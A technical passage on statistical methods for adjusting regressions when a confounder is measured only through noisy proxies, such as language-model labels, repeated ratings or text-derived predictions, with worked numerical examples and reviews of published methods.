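Replacing predictions with true values where they exist hardly helps. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines this as one of several strategies for combining human and model labels. In the hospital example, using the true severity for 1,000 of the 10,000 patients and the classifier's labels for the rest would lower the false effect only from 0.112 to 0.104. The true values are more useful for measuring how the errors affect the estimate.

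Several methods do this for a predicted outcome. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), by Naoki Egami and colleagues, introduced design-based supervised learning. Experts code a random sample of documents, a model predicts the code for all of them, and each document that the experts coded gets a corrected value:

corrected value = prediction + (true value − prediction) / probability of selection

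Documents that the experts don't code keep their predictions. If experts code one document in ten and the model predicts 0.3 for a document they code as 1, its corrected value is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3. No single document can have a true value of 7.3, but over many documents the corrected values have the right average, whatever mistakes the model makes. The researcher only has to know each document's probability of being selected for expert coding and keep it above zero.

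These corrected values work as an outcome, but as a control they would be a very noisy proxy.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, likewise develop their main example for a predicted outcome and leave predicted covariates to an appendix. In the main example, the researcher regresses the model's labels on the covariates, regresses the labelling errors on the same covariates in the validation sample, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. Ludwig and colleagues also found that changing the model or the prompt could change the size and even the sign of an uncorrected coefficient, so a researcher could try prompts until one gave the desired result. After the correction, the coefficients estimate the same quantity whichever prompt is used, so the researcher has less to gain from searching.

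Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the quantity that a regression minimises, such as the sum of squared errors. With predicted covariates, the corrected quantity can lose the bowl shape that guarantees a single minimum (*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*), and the method's confidence intervals are then unreliable.

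The same paper therefore recommends correcting the final estimate instead, a method called Predict-Then-Debias, which does cover a predicted control. It takes three regressions:

1. Adjust for the prediction in the cases without true values.
2. Adjust for the true confounder in the validation sample.
3. Adjust for the prediction in the validation sample.

The corrected estimate is the first result plus the second minus the third. In the hospital example, this is 0.112 + (0 − 0.112) = 0. With ratings that reflect the ice cream queues, it is −0.25 + (0 + 0.25) = 0, whereas subtracting the noise variance made that bias worse.

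The second regression is unbiased on its own, so the predictions only make the estimate more precise. A tuned version of the method gives the predictions more weight when they are more informative. The table shows the gain in precision in the linear example, with ratings for 1,000 days and thermometer readings for a random 100 of them. The outcome noise again has variance 1.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
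|---|---|---|
| Adjust for the ratings on all days | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Use only the 100 days with thermometer readings | 0 | 0.12 |
| Predict-Then-Debias, tuned | 0 | 0.06 |
| Subtract a noise variance estimated from the 100 days | 0 | 0.05 |

Predict-Then-Debias is as precise here as about 350 days of thermometer readings. Subtracting the noise variance is slightly more precise, but only because the ratings in this example have classical error. Few researchers can be sure that theirs do, so it seems worth accepting the small loss of precision to avoid that assumption.

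Predict-Then-Debias also worked in a test on real housing price data. The regression included income, road density and the brightness of night lights. A computer vision model had predicted the last two from daytime satellite images. In each of 10,000 trials, the researchers drew 40,000 locations and used the true values for only 1,500. Treating the predictions as true consistently overstated the coefficient of night lights. Using only the 1,500 locations gave estimates that were right on average but so variable that some were further off than the uncorrected ones. Predict-Then-Debias was approximately unbiased and less variable than using the 1,500 locations alone.

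The validation sample must be drawn from the study itself with known selection probabilities, so the 101 smoking notes from another source would not qualify. The probabilities can differ between patients. For example, a researcher could check a larger share of the patients whom the classifier labels as current smokers and give each of them less weight in the calculation.

The corrected estimate can only be as good as the values the researcher accepts as true. If those values were thermometer readings with a reliability of 0.9, the estimates would centre on about 0.06, the same false effect that remains after adjusting for such readings directly. For many concepts, the only available standard is human judgement. In Ivey and colleagues' study, the human raters agreed with one another at only about 0.70, slightly less than GPT-5.4 agreed with their median rating. Canen and Enamorado address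 this problem in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026). They doubt that political scientists could ever be fully confident of the exact slant of a news article or the emotion in a speech, so researchers are left with several imperfect measurements and no true one.

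## Can several noisy proxies do what one cannot?

Researchers who can never observe the true confounder can often take several noisy measurements of it. For example, two groups of people can rate the heat of the same day, or two language models can label the same hospital notes. If the errors are independent, comparing the measurements shows how large the errors are, which researchers can't learn from a single proxy. How much the extra proxies help depends on whether the analyst pools them or uses one to correct another.

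### Pooling the proxies

In the linear example, suppose a second group rates the heat of each day, with the same noise variance of 0.25 and errors independent of the first group's. Averaging the two sets of ratings halves the noise variance to 0.125. The remaining share becomes

θ = 0.125 / (0.75 + 0.125) = 0.14

instead of 0.25, and the false effect of ice cream falls from 0.125 to 0.07. With k sets of ratings the share is 1/(3k + 1), so four sets leave 8 percent of the confounding and ten leave 3 percent. No finite number leaves none.

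Pooling helps much less when raters share some of their errors. Suppose half of the noise variance is common to all raters, perhaps because humid days feel hotter to everyone. Averaging then can't reduce the noise variance below 0.125, so a thousand sets of ratings would do no better than two sets with independent errors.

The analyst can also enter all the proxies in the regression separately. Bollinger and Minier prove that this leaves the least bias in the treatment's coefficient. The regression in effect uses the weighted average with the least noise, so the analyst needn't know which proxy is best. A plain average can leave more confounding than the best proxy alone. If the second group's ratings had a noise variance of 1, for example, the plain average would leave 29 percent of the confounding, the better ratings alone would leave 25 percent, and entering both separately would leave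 21 percent.

Bollinger and Minier apply this to economic growth across countries, using literacy and enrolment in primary and secondary school as three proxies for human capital. Economists often test such regressions with extreme bounds analysis, in which they try different sets of controls and distrust any coefficient that varies widely. But if the controls are proxies for the same thing, the regressions with fewer of them are more biased. Bollinger and Minier's bounds differed sharply from the extreme bounds.

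The usual way to pool labels is a majority vote. If three classifiers in the hospital example are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority label is right 97 percent of the time. Adjusting for that label still leaves 16 percent of the confounding, a false effect of about 0.04. Egami and Shin warn that a vote may reduce the errors but doesn't justify treating its result as the truth.

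### Using one proxy to correct another

Call the two sets of ratings W₁ = U + e₁ and W₂ = U + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Then

Var(W₁) = Var(U) + Var(e₁)

Cov(W₁, W₂) = Var(U)

The variance of a single proxy includes its noise, but the covariance of the two proxies does not. An analyst can therefore estimate γ without attenuation by dividing by the covariance:

Cov(W₂, Y) / Cov(W₂, W₁) = γ Var(U) / Var(U) = γ

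Economists call this an instrumental-variables estimate, with W₂ as the instrument for W₁. With ice cream sales in the regression, the same substitution replaces the 1.25 in the earlier pair of equations with 1.0:

1.0 b_T + 0.5 b_W = 0.5

0.5 b_T + 1.0 b_W = 1.0

The solution is b_W = 1 and b_T = 0, so the false effect of ice cream disappears.

Statistical software usually gets this result in two steps. It first regresses W₁ on sales and W₂, which gives the prediction 0.125T + 0.75W₂, and then regresses deaths on sales and this prediction. The same weights removed the confounding earlier, when a model learned them from thermometer readings. A second set of ratings can replace the thermometer because W₁ is the outcome in the first step, and noise in the outcome doesn't bias the weights. The estimate is less precise, however. If the outcome noise has variance 1, it needs about 1.35 times as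 many days to match the precision of a regression that adjusts for the true temperature.

Economists have used repeated measurements in this way for decades. Ashenfelter and Krueger (1994) asked twins about each other's schooling as well as their own, which gave two reports of each person's education. Gillen and colleagues (2019) used repeated measurements in experiments. They also swapped the roles of the two measurements and averaged the two estimates, which uses the data more fully.

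The method depends on the independence of the errors. If e₁ and e₂ have a covariance of c, the estimated effect of a useless treatment is

γδc / (Var(R) + c)

An instrument corrects only for errors that the proxies don't share. In the linear example, ratings that share half their noise variance have c = 0.125 and leave a false effect of 0.07. If both groups of raters make exactly the same errors, c is 0.25 and the false effect is 0.125, the same as with one set of ratings.

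### Making a second measurement by splitting the data

Canen and Enamorado propose a way to get an instrument for a predicted variable without new data or hand-labelled cases. Suppose a language model scores a large collection of speeches. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the speeches at random into an analysis set and an instrument set.
2. For each speech in the analysis set, find the most similar speech in the instrument set.
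3. Have the model score both speeches.
4. Use the matched speech's score as the instrument for the original speech's score.

Similar speeches should have similar true values, so the two scores are correlated. Each score also contains noise from random variation in the model's output. If that noise is independent from speech to speech, the matched score is a valid instrument. The split and the matching must not depend on the outcome, and no speech may be the match for more than one other. Imperfect matches make the estimate less precise but don't bias it in large samples, provided the outcome's own noise is unrelated to the text.

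Canen and Enamorado tested the split-sample method on simulated documents with a true coefficient of −2, repeating each setting 500 times. With 20,000 documents and a medium amount of noise, the typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.68 for ordinary regression and 0.17 for the split-sample method. Adding documents made the split-sample method more accurate but barely changed the error of ordinary regression. Ordinary regression did better only with little noise and 5,000 documents, with an error of 0.18 compared with 0.25, because the bias was small and good matches were scarce.

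Another simulation used a model that gave the wrong weight to features of the text, in the same way for every document. With 20,000 documents and medium noise, ordinary regression had an error of 1.01 and the split-sample method had an error of 0.92. The correction barely helped because the model made the same mistake on a document and its match.

This is a serious restriction for predicted confounders. Canen and Enamorado assume that the model's average output for a text is the true value, so their method corrects only the variation around that average. A language model that consistently rates formal writing as competent will do so in both halves of the data. Using a different model for each half helps only if the models make different errors, and models trained on similar text may not. Closer matches can make the problem worse, because a model is more likely to make the same error on two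 nearly identical texts.

They applied the method to more than 544,000 speeches in German state parliaments. An earlier study had scored how closely each speech resembled those that women typically give, and found that speeches with higher scores got less applause. After the correction, the score's coefficient went from −0.100 to −0.138. The coefficient of the speaker's own sex, which the records give exactly, changed too, rising from 0.034 to 0.056 in the regression for interjections. Noise in one variable can affect the coefficients of the others. These changes fit the theory but don't confirm it, because nobody knows the true values.

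A second application, to political risk and Chinese firms' spending on poverty relief, is less persuasive. Canen and Enamorado lacked the original texts, so they matched firms on components of the noisy risk index itself, which tends to pair firms with similar errors. The key coefficient rose from 0.016 to 0.021, but the new estimate had a standard error of 0.007.

### Finding the error rates from three labels

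With three independent labels, an analyst can work out how accurate each one is without checking any of them. Suppose that half the hospital patients are severely ill and that three classifiers are right 95, 90 and 80 percent of the time. Their labels then have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 with true severity. If their errors are independent, the correlation between two labels is the product of their correlations with the truth, so the analyst observes 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The accuracy of the first classifier follows from these three figures:

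√(0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48) = 0.9

which means that it is right 95 percent of the time. When the two kinds of mistake are not equally common, the analyst also needs to know how often all three labels agree. The analyst must assume that at least one classifier does better than chance, because exchanging "severe" and "not severe" throughout would fit the data equally well.

Egami and Shin use this principle in a general method called debiased inference with multiple imperfect measurements. The method estimates each model's error rates separately for different kinds of text and for different values of the outcome and covariates, then replaces each label with a number that equals the true label on average. For a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time, these numbers are 1.125 for "severe" and −0.125 for "not severe", which are the entries of the inverse matrix used earlier to recover the true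 counts.

The error rates are themselves estimates, so Egami and Shin combine the numbers M₁, M₂ and M₃ from three models in a way that makes small mistakes cancel:

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

If wrong error rates make each M average 1.05 instead of 1 for severe patients, this combination averages 0.992. A fourth model can improve precision further, but one that barely does better than chance can reduce it.

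This method can give badly wrong results when classifiers share mistakes. Suppose all three classifiers are right 90 percent of the time, but two of them make identical mistakes. Their labels then have a correlation of 1 with each other and 0.64 with the third classifier's. The calculation above gives √(1 × 0.64 / 0.64) = 1 for each of the two, which would make them perfect, and it puts the third classifier's accuracy at only 82 percent. An analyst who believed this would adjust for the label those two share and keep the whole false effect of 0.112.

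Egami and Shin's assumption is weaker than complete independence. It allows the models to make related mistakes if those mistakes come from features, such as a text's length or difficulty, for which the method estimates separate error rates. Egami and Shin recommend choosing models from different families and varying the prompts at random. With more than three labels, the analyst can test whether the pattern of agreement fits independent errors. But if every model misreads the same notes, a test based on agreement can't detect it, because the shared mistakes themselves make the models agree.

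### Modelling the confounder itself

Another approach, structural equation modeling, treats the confounder U as an unknown quantity. The model has one equation for each measurement, such as W₁ = U + e₁, and others relating U to treatment and outcome. Software then looks for the coefficients and noise variances that best reproduce the observed variances and covariances. With two sets of heat ratings and linear relationships, this gives the same answer as using one set as an instrument, but the model can also handle dozens of questions about several traits.

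Westfall and Yarkoni show what difference this makes in data from 604 people in Oregon. They completed two personality inventories, one measuring the "Big Five" traits and the other, HEXACO, measuring six. They also reported how often they did 400 things, from chewing gum to yelling at a stranger, which other researchers had grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Personality researchers believe that three of the traits (extraversion, conscientiousness and openness) are essentially the same in both inventories, so once an analysis accounts for one version of such a trait, the other version should not help predict behaviour.

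Ordinary regression on the total scores contradicted this, because both versions of every trait appeared to predict many of the behaviours independently. In structural equation models, however, the two versions of the three shared traits almost never made separate contributions. HEXACO's emotionality and the Big Five's neuroticism, which researchers consider similar but distinct, still made separate contributions to many behaviours in these models. HEXACO's sixth trait, honesty-humility, also predicted some behaviours beyond the Big Five, much as it had in ordinary regression.

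These models need large samples. In an ordinary regression, a noisier control usually makes it easier to find a significant effect of treatment. In a structural equation model, it makes it harder, because the model accounts for the uncertainty in the adjustment. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated a treatment that was measured without error and correlated 0.7 with the confounder. The table shows roughly how many cases gave an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

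| True correlation of treatment and outcome, confounder held constant | Confounder measured exactly | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

When the confounding was weak, noise mattered much less, and about 1,000 cases were enough to detect the smallest effect even at a reliability of 0.4.

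### Estimating everything at once

Perrett and Kanopka recommend a Bayesian version of this approach for traits that researchers measure with tests and questionnaires. In their college example, the model has three parts, which the software estimates together:

- The probability of each answer depends on the person's motivation and on how difficult and how informative the question is.
- The probability of attending college depends on motivation.
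- Income depends on motivation and college.

The software draws many plausible values of each person's motivation and averages the effect of college over them. It uses college attendance to help predict motivation, just as ice cream sales helped to predict temperature. It also uses income, which is safe here because the software draws from the range of plausible values rather than using a single best guess for each person.

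They ran their college simulation 1,000 times to compare this model with the usual methods. The true effect of college was 0.2, or about 0.14 standard deviations of income.

| Measure of motivation | Bias with regression (standard deviations) | Bias with weighting (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.050 | 0.126 |
| Ability estimate from a test model | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All 100 answers | 0.048 | 0.103 |

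Even the smallest of these biases is about a third of the true effect. The test model gives more weight to informative questions, but this did not help in the regression. A 100-question test of this kind has a reliability of roughly 0.95. At that reliability, the formula for θ predicts a bias of about 0.055 standard deviations under regression. The joint model's estimates were unbiased. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true effect 95 percent of the time, more often than those of any other method, even though they were no longer.

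A simulation favours a model that matches how the researchers generated the data. The experiment on mathematics training is a harder test because its true relationships are unknown. There, the joint model estimated an effect of 0.73, compared with 0.76 in the full experiment and 1.19 to 1.24 from ordinary regression. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one dataset.

The joint model assumes the confounder has linear effects, and Perrett and Kanopka acknowledge that the estimate would be biased if it doesn't. Combining the model with flexible machine learning is difficult because popular methods such as decision trees predict in steps, while the software needs smooth curves. The model also assumes the answers are independent once motivation is known. If some people answer every question to look good, the model will treat that tendency as part of their motivation.

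### One proxy for the treatment and one for the outcome

Proximal causal inference, which Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues developed from 2018, also uses two proxies but relaxes a different requirement for each. *ProximalFM* (2026) describes the roles of the two proxies, which both carry information about U. The treatment-side proxy, Z, may also be directly related to the treatment, and the outcome-side proxy, W, may also affect the outcome directly. But the treatment must not affect W, Z must not affect the outcome, and the two proxies must be independent of each other once U and the other covariates are known.

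In the ice cream example, Z could be the heat ratings of people who also react to the queues at the ice cream stands. W could be the number of swimmers, which rises with temperature and may itself lead to more deaths. Suppose that Z = U + 0.5T + noise and W = U + noise. Using Z as the instrument for W gives

1.0 b_T + 0.5 b_W = 0.5

1.0 b_T + 1.25 b_W = 1.25

and the solution is again b_W = 1 and b_T = 0. Subtracting the noise variance from the same leaky ratings gave −0.5. The roles matter, because exchanging the two proxies would also give −0.5. The method would fail, too, if swimmers bought much of the ice cream, since W would then be related to sales for a reason other than the heat.

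The method also works for yes-or-no variables. Suppose a second classifier in the hospital example labels each patient from a different set of notes. It is also right 90 percent of the time, its errors are independent of the first classifier's, and the analyst doesn't know either classifier's error rate.

| Drug | First label | Share with second label "severe" | Share returning to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
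| Yes | Severe | 0.878 | 0.589 |
| No | Severe | 0.654 | 0.477 |
| Yes | Not severe | 0.346 | 0.323 |
| No | Not severe | 0.122 | 0.211 |

All four groups lie on one straight line:

share returning = 0.15 + 0.5 × share with second label "severe"

Among patients with the same first label, the treated ones return more often, but the second label shows that they are also sicker, by exactly enough to explain the difference. The drug therefore has no effect. If it prevented 15 returns per 100 patients, the two treated groups would lie on a parallel line 0.15 lower. Statisticians call the function on the right a bridge function because it converts W into a quantity that U affects the same way it affects the outcome.

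Both proxies must carry enough information about U. If the two classifiers were right only 60 percent of the time, the share of second labels that are "severe" would differ between the two treated groups by 0.026 instead of 0.53. Small chance variations would then change the slope of the line almost arbitrarily. Each proxy also needs at least as many categories as the confounder, so two yes-or-no labels can't stand in for a severity scale with three levels.

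With many proxies or continuous ones, the line becomes an unknown curve in many dimensions, which is hard to estimate reliably. For such cases, *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) proposes learning a short summary of all the proxies that makes the treatment groups comparable, and adjusting for that summary. This avoids assigning roles to the proxies. It presumably works best when the proxies together nearly determine the confounder, as the pixels of an image might but two heat ratings do not.

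### What happens when the proxies miss something

Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions*, studied what happens when these conditions fail. Their example is right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into an intensive-care patient's heart to monitor it. Earlier analyses of the procedure's effect on survival adjusted for 71 patient characteristics, but critics still suspected confounding. Cui and colleagues then used measurements from early in each patient's stay, such as blood tests, as proxies for underlying health.

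These proxies can't account for differences between doctors. If doctors' training leads them to favour both catheterisation and other treatments that affect survival, that training is a confounder that no blood test reflects. Cobzaru and colleagues show that in a linear model the resulting bias is proportional to the missing confounder's effect on the outcome, so in that respect the method is no better than ordinary adjustment with a missing confounder.

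The bias can be much worse when the two proxies share an additional cause, even if that cause affects neither treatment nor outcome. Cobzaru and colleagues find that it can exceed the bias of the crude estimate and has no upper limit. In the formula for shared errors, γδc/(Var(R) + c), c is negative if the additional cause raises one proxy and lowers the other, which shrinks the denominator. In the linear example with noisier proxies, a covariance of −0.5 would give a false effect of −1, twice the size of the crude one and in the opposite direction. As c approached −0.75, the estimate would grow without limit. Adjusting for a single proxy with classical error can't reverse the bias or make it larger than that of the crude estimate.

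### Two proxies from text

The main practical difficulty is finding two proxies that meet the conditions. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, suggest making them from written records. When nobody has recorded or labelled the confounder, they take two separate pieces of text about each person, such as a nurse's notes and a heart scan report, and use a different language model to predict the confounder from each. Both texts must predate the treatment, to avoid leakage.

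Using two models on a single text is not enough, because anything misleading in the text can affect both guesses. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, guesses from separate texts gave estimates of 1.30 with one model and 1.34 with two. Guesses from the same text gave 1.43 with one model and 1.41 with two, and both intervals excluded the true effect.

In theory, one model is enough if the texts are independent given the confounder. Chen and colleagues found otherwise with real notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database, to which they added simulated treatments and outcomes. Because they knew the true diagnoses, they could check whether the two guesses at a diagnosis, one from each text, were still related among patients who shared the same true diagnosis. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no relation. When one model, FLAN-T5, read both texts, the odds ratios in three settings ranged from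 1.6 to 2.4. When a second model, OLMo, read one of the texts, the odds ratios fell to between 1.1 and 1.3, and the bias also fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that FLAN-T5 relied on what it had learned in training and gave similar answers whatever the notes contained.

Researchers without the true diagnoses can't run this check, so Chen and colleagues suggest calculating the odds ratio between the two guesses without holding the confounder constant. If it is close to 1, at least one guess contains little information. If it is very high, the guesses probably share something besides the confounder. With an upper limit of 2, the two settings that passed had little bias, while those that failed were often biased. In one setting that failed, lung cancer affected both sets of notes but was not among the recorded variables. In another, the guesses about high blood pressure were right only about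 half the time.

The upper limit has to be chosen carefully, because accurate guesses also produce a high odds ratio. Two independent classifiers that are right 90 percent of the time, like those in the hospital example, have an odds ratio of about 21. A limit of 2 would reject them, although they remove the confounding completely. Chen and colleagues let analysts set the limit using their knowledge of the subject, but choosing it sensibly requires some idea of how accurate the guesses are.

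## What can be learned when the size of the error is unknown?

Many researchers have one proxy, no second measurement and no cases in which they know the confounder's true value. They usually add the proxy to the regression, and if the treatment's coefficient hardly changes, they conclude that confounding is not a serious problem.

This check is weak when the proxy is poor. For example, adjusting for heat ratings with a reliability of 0.1 lowered the false effect of ice cream only from 0.50 to 0.46.

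### Regressing the proxy on the treatment

As an alternative, Pei and colleagues regress the proxy on the treatment, which they call a balancing test. In the linear example, the slope is 0.5 no matter how noisy the ratings are. A slope clearly different from zero shows that days of high and low sales differ in heat. If heat also affects deaths, the crude estimate is confounded.

Researchers can also test formally whether the treatment's coefficient moved. In large samples, the t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) are related by

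1/t²(movement) = 1/t²(balance) + 1/t²(proxy)

where the last term is for the proxy's coefficient in the outcome regression. The movement therefore always has the smallest t-statistic of the three. With 400 days of data, ratings with a reliability of 0.1 and outcome noise with variance 1, the values are about 2.4 for the movement, 3.2 for the balancing test and 3.7 for the proxy.

The gap between the two tests can be much wider. Pei and colleagues considered samples of 100 in which noise makes up 85 percent of the variance left in the proxy after removing the part the treatment predicts. Even when the confounding was strongest, the test for movement detected it at most 65 percent of the time, while the balancing test detected it almost every time.

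They illustrate this with data on 1,773 American men. After adjustment for a test of knowledge about jobs, work experience, race and place of residence, each extra year of schooling was associated with an increase of 0.061 in log wages, or about 6 percent in wages. Family background might confound this estimate, so they also adjusted for three rough measures of it: the mother's education, whether the household had a library card when the man was 14, and his height. The estimate fell only to 0.059.

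In the balancing tests, however, men with one more year of schooling had mothers with 0.25 more years of education, even with the same adjustments. The men were also 1.3 percentage points more likely to have grown up with a library card, and 0.07 inches taller. The joint p-value for the three differences was practically zero, so chance is not a credible explanation. Schooling is related to family background in these data, and the three measures are too crude to remove the influence of family background.

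The fall from 0.061 to 0.059 is estimated much more precisely than either number, because both estimates come from the same men and vary together from sample to sample. The fall had a p-value of 0.084, even though each estimate has a standard error of 0.006, three times the size of the fall.

A balancing test detects confounding but does not remove it. The schooling data do not show whether the true return is below 0.059, or by how much, because men also misreport their schooling, which pulls the estimate down. Passing the test does not prove that confounding is absent, since a proxy unrelated to the confounder would also pass. A variable can also be unbalanced without affecting the outcome, in which case the imbalance does not bias the estimate.

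### Trying a range of reliabilities

An analyst who wants a corrected estimate can guess the reliability and see how much the answer depends on the guess. Westfall and Yarkoni propose this for studies with only one measurement of a confounder, such as a single question about parents' education. The analyst fixes the noise variance at (1 − assumed reliability) times the proxy's observed variance, corrects the estimate, and repeats this for other values. In the linear example, where the true reliability is 0.8, the results are:

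| Assumed reliability of the ratings | Corrected effect of ice cream |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 |

Assuming too little error leaves some confounding behind, while assuming too much overcorrects, and the bias from overcorrecting grows faster. An analyst who assumes a reliability of 0.5 ends up as far from the truth as one who ignored temperature altogether. Still, any assumed reliability between 0.68 and 1 gives a better estimate than not correcting for the error.

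The most useful result is the reliability at which the conclusion changes. If each unit of ice cream really added 0.3 deaths, every figure in the right-hand column would be 0.3 higher, and the estimated effect would stay positive for any reliability above about 0.58. The analyst would then only need to argue that the ratings are more reliable than that.

Westfall and Yarkoni tried the procedure on the Oregon personality data, using total scores to predict illegal drug use. Honesty-humility predicted drug use beyond the Big Five only if the scores had a reliability of at least 0.78. The two versions of agreeableness each made a separate contribution only if the reliability was above 0.92. The data also included answers to individual questions, so the researchers could estimate the reliabilities. The estimates were 0.73 and 0.79 for agreeableness, well below the 0.92 threshold. For the honesty-humility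 analysis they averaged 0.74, just short of 0.78.

These calculations assume a linear model. For other estimators of treatment effects, Kim and Song cite Battistin and Chesher's approximation of the bias that small errors cause.

### Bounds without a reliability

The data themselves rule out some reliabilities. Frisch's two regressions bracket the slope on a single noisy variable, and they do the same when the regression includes an accurately measured treatment. Regressing deaths on sales and ratings gives the ratings a coefficient of 0.75, which is the lowest value that temperature's effect can have. Regressing ratings on sales and deaths gives deaths a coefficient of 0.43 if the outcome noise has variance 1, and the reciprocal, 2.33, is the highest value. By Cochran's formula, the effect of ice cream is

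0.5 − 0.5 × (effect of temperature)

so it lies between −0.67 and 0.125. The lower limit corresponds to a reliability of 0.46. If the ratings were any noisier, temperature and sales together would have to explain more than all of the variation in deaths.

Econometricians now call this approach partial identification, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes Frisch's bounds as perhaps its first well-known result. Calculating the range doesn't require knowing the reliability, but it does require assuming that the error is classical. The range is often too wide to settle the question, and here it includes zero, a small harmful effect and a large protective one.

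Further assumptions can narrow it. Chalak and Kim (2019), in *Measurement Error in Multiple Equations*, let the analyst limit either the noise or the share of the outcome that the true variables could explain. If the noise variance is no larger than the variance of temperature that sales do not predict, the lower limit rises from −0.67 to −0.25. If temperature and sales explain at most 60 percent of the variation in deaths, it rises to −0.13. (In the example they explain 50 percent.)

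A second outcome can help without any such judgement. Suppose temperature also affects the number of people treated for heatstroke, with the same strength and separate noise of the same size. The ratings must then be accurate enough to account for their relation to both outcomes, which raises the lower limit to −0.33.

Chalak and Kim applied this idea to the dispute over cash flow and investment. They analysed firms' investment, saving and debt together, since all three may depend on the investment opportunities that Tobin's q measures badly. Cash flow can have zero effect on all three only if measured q has low reliability. If measured q is even moderately reliable, higher cash flow raises investment and saving and lowers debt.

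The bounds can disappear when the treatment is noisy too. Klepper and Leamer (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, assume that every variable may contain error, and that the errors are unrelated to one another and to the true values. The analyst regresses each variable on all the others and solves each fitted equation for the outcome. If every coefficient has the same sign in all the equations, the true coefficients lie within the range of these estimates. If any coefficient's sign differs between equations, the possible values have no limit.

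For the ice cream data, the three equations give sales coefficients of 0.125, −0.67 and 12. The signs differ, so an analyst who suspects noise of unknown size in the sales figures can conclude nothing about the effect. If each unit of sales really added one death, the sales coefficients would be 1.13, 0.33 and 2.44. The ratings' coefficients would also all be positive, so the effect would have to lie between 0.33 and 2.44.

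When there is no limit, the analyst can restore one by using prior knowledge to cap either the errors or the R² that exact measurements would give. *Consistent sets of estimates for regressions with correlated or uncorrelated measurement errors* (Bekker, Kapteyn and Wansbeek, 1985) also allows the errors in different variables to be correlated, provided the analyst can limit their variances and covariances. This would suit a study in which one language model scores both the confounder and the outcome, as long as its errors are unrelated to the true values.

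### What a stable coefficient is worth

Economists have tried to turn the informal check on coefficient movement into a calculation. In 2005 Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber asked how strongly the unobserved confounders would have to be related to the treatment, compared with the observed controls, to explain away an estimate. Oster (2016), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, extended this to give a corrected estimate. The simplest version, which Oster offers as an approximation, is

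corrected = adjusted − s × (crude − adjusted) × (R²max − R²adjusted) / (R²adjusted − R²crude)

The selection ratio s compares how strongly the unobserved and observed parts of the confounding are related to the treatment. R²max is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression with all the confounders would explain. The researcher can't get either value from the data and has to assume both.

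The formula uses both how far the coefficient moves and how much the controls explain. If a control raises R² only slightly, a stable coefficient is weak evidence. Oster examined 76 results from 27 well-cited economics papers that used this kind of check, and only two of the papers mentioned the change in R².

The formula works perfectly in the linear example if the researcher knows R²max. The R² is 0.125 for sales alone, 0.406 with the ratings and 0.5 with the true temperature. With s = 1, the corrected estimate is

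0.125 − 0.375 × (0.5 − 0.406) / (0.406 − 0.125) = 0

We can split temperature into the part that the ratings predict, 0.8W, and the part that they miss. With classical error, the ratio of covariance with sales to variance is the same for both parts, which is what s = 1 means. Knowing R²max is then equivalent to knowing the reliability, so the method replaces one unknown number with another.

Altonji and colleagues set R²max to 1. In the linear example this gives −0.67, the same as the lower limit from Frisch's regressions, because both are calculated as if the true variables explained the outcome completely. Setting R²max to 1 makes little sense for yes-or-no outcomes. In the hospital example it would put the drug's effect at −1.87, but a difference between two rates can't be below −1.

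Oster suggests setting R²max to 1.3 times the R² of the regression with controls. The factor of 1.3 comes from 65 results of randomised experiments, in which controls should hardly matter. About 90 percent of these results survived the correction with this factor, compared with about 45 percent of the results from non-randomised studies. But randomised experiments show how much coefficients move by chance, not how noisy a particular proxy is. The rule gives −0.04 with the original heat ratings, which is close to the truth, but 0.40 with ratings whose reliability is 0.1. A bad proxy explains little of the outcome, so 1.3 times the R² with that proxy is still far below the R² with the true confounder.

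Oster also tested the method on wage data constructed so that the true return to schooling was known. Oster hid various family background variables in turn and found that the range from the adjusted to the corrected estimate contained the true value in 89 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for the ordinary confidence interval. This is encouraging for missing variables, but the test used the correct R²max and did not add noise to the remaining variables.

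*Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2022) objects that these methods usually treat the observed controls as uncorrelated with the omitted variables. It proposes a method that allows any correlation between them and reports a breakdown point, which is how strong selection on the omitted variables must be, relative to selection on the observed ones, to overturn the finding. When the method was applied to a study of the American frontier's influence on modern attitudes, results based on questionnaires were often fragile, while those based on elections and property taxes were robust.

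A noisy proxy makes such a comparison hard to interpret. Once we know the temperature, the ratings add no information about sales, so selection on temperature is infinitely stronger than selection on the ratings. But if we define the omitted variable as only the part of temperature that the ratings miss, the ratio is 0.5. A researcher who finds a breakdown point of, say, 1 reassuring therefore has to specify what the omitted variable is.

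### When the proxy is a prediction

Most of these methods still work under some departures from classical error. Compressed or rescaled predictions cause no problem, because the treatment's coefficient does not depend on the proxy's units. Random mistakes in a yes-or-no label are also acceptable if they are nondifferential. In the hospital example, the chance of the label "severe" rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with true severity, regardless of treatment or outcome, so the label behaves like a rescaled measurement with unrelated noise.

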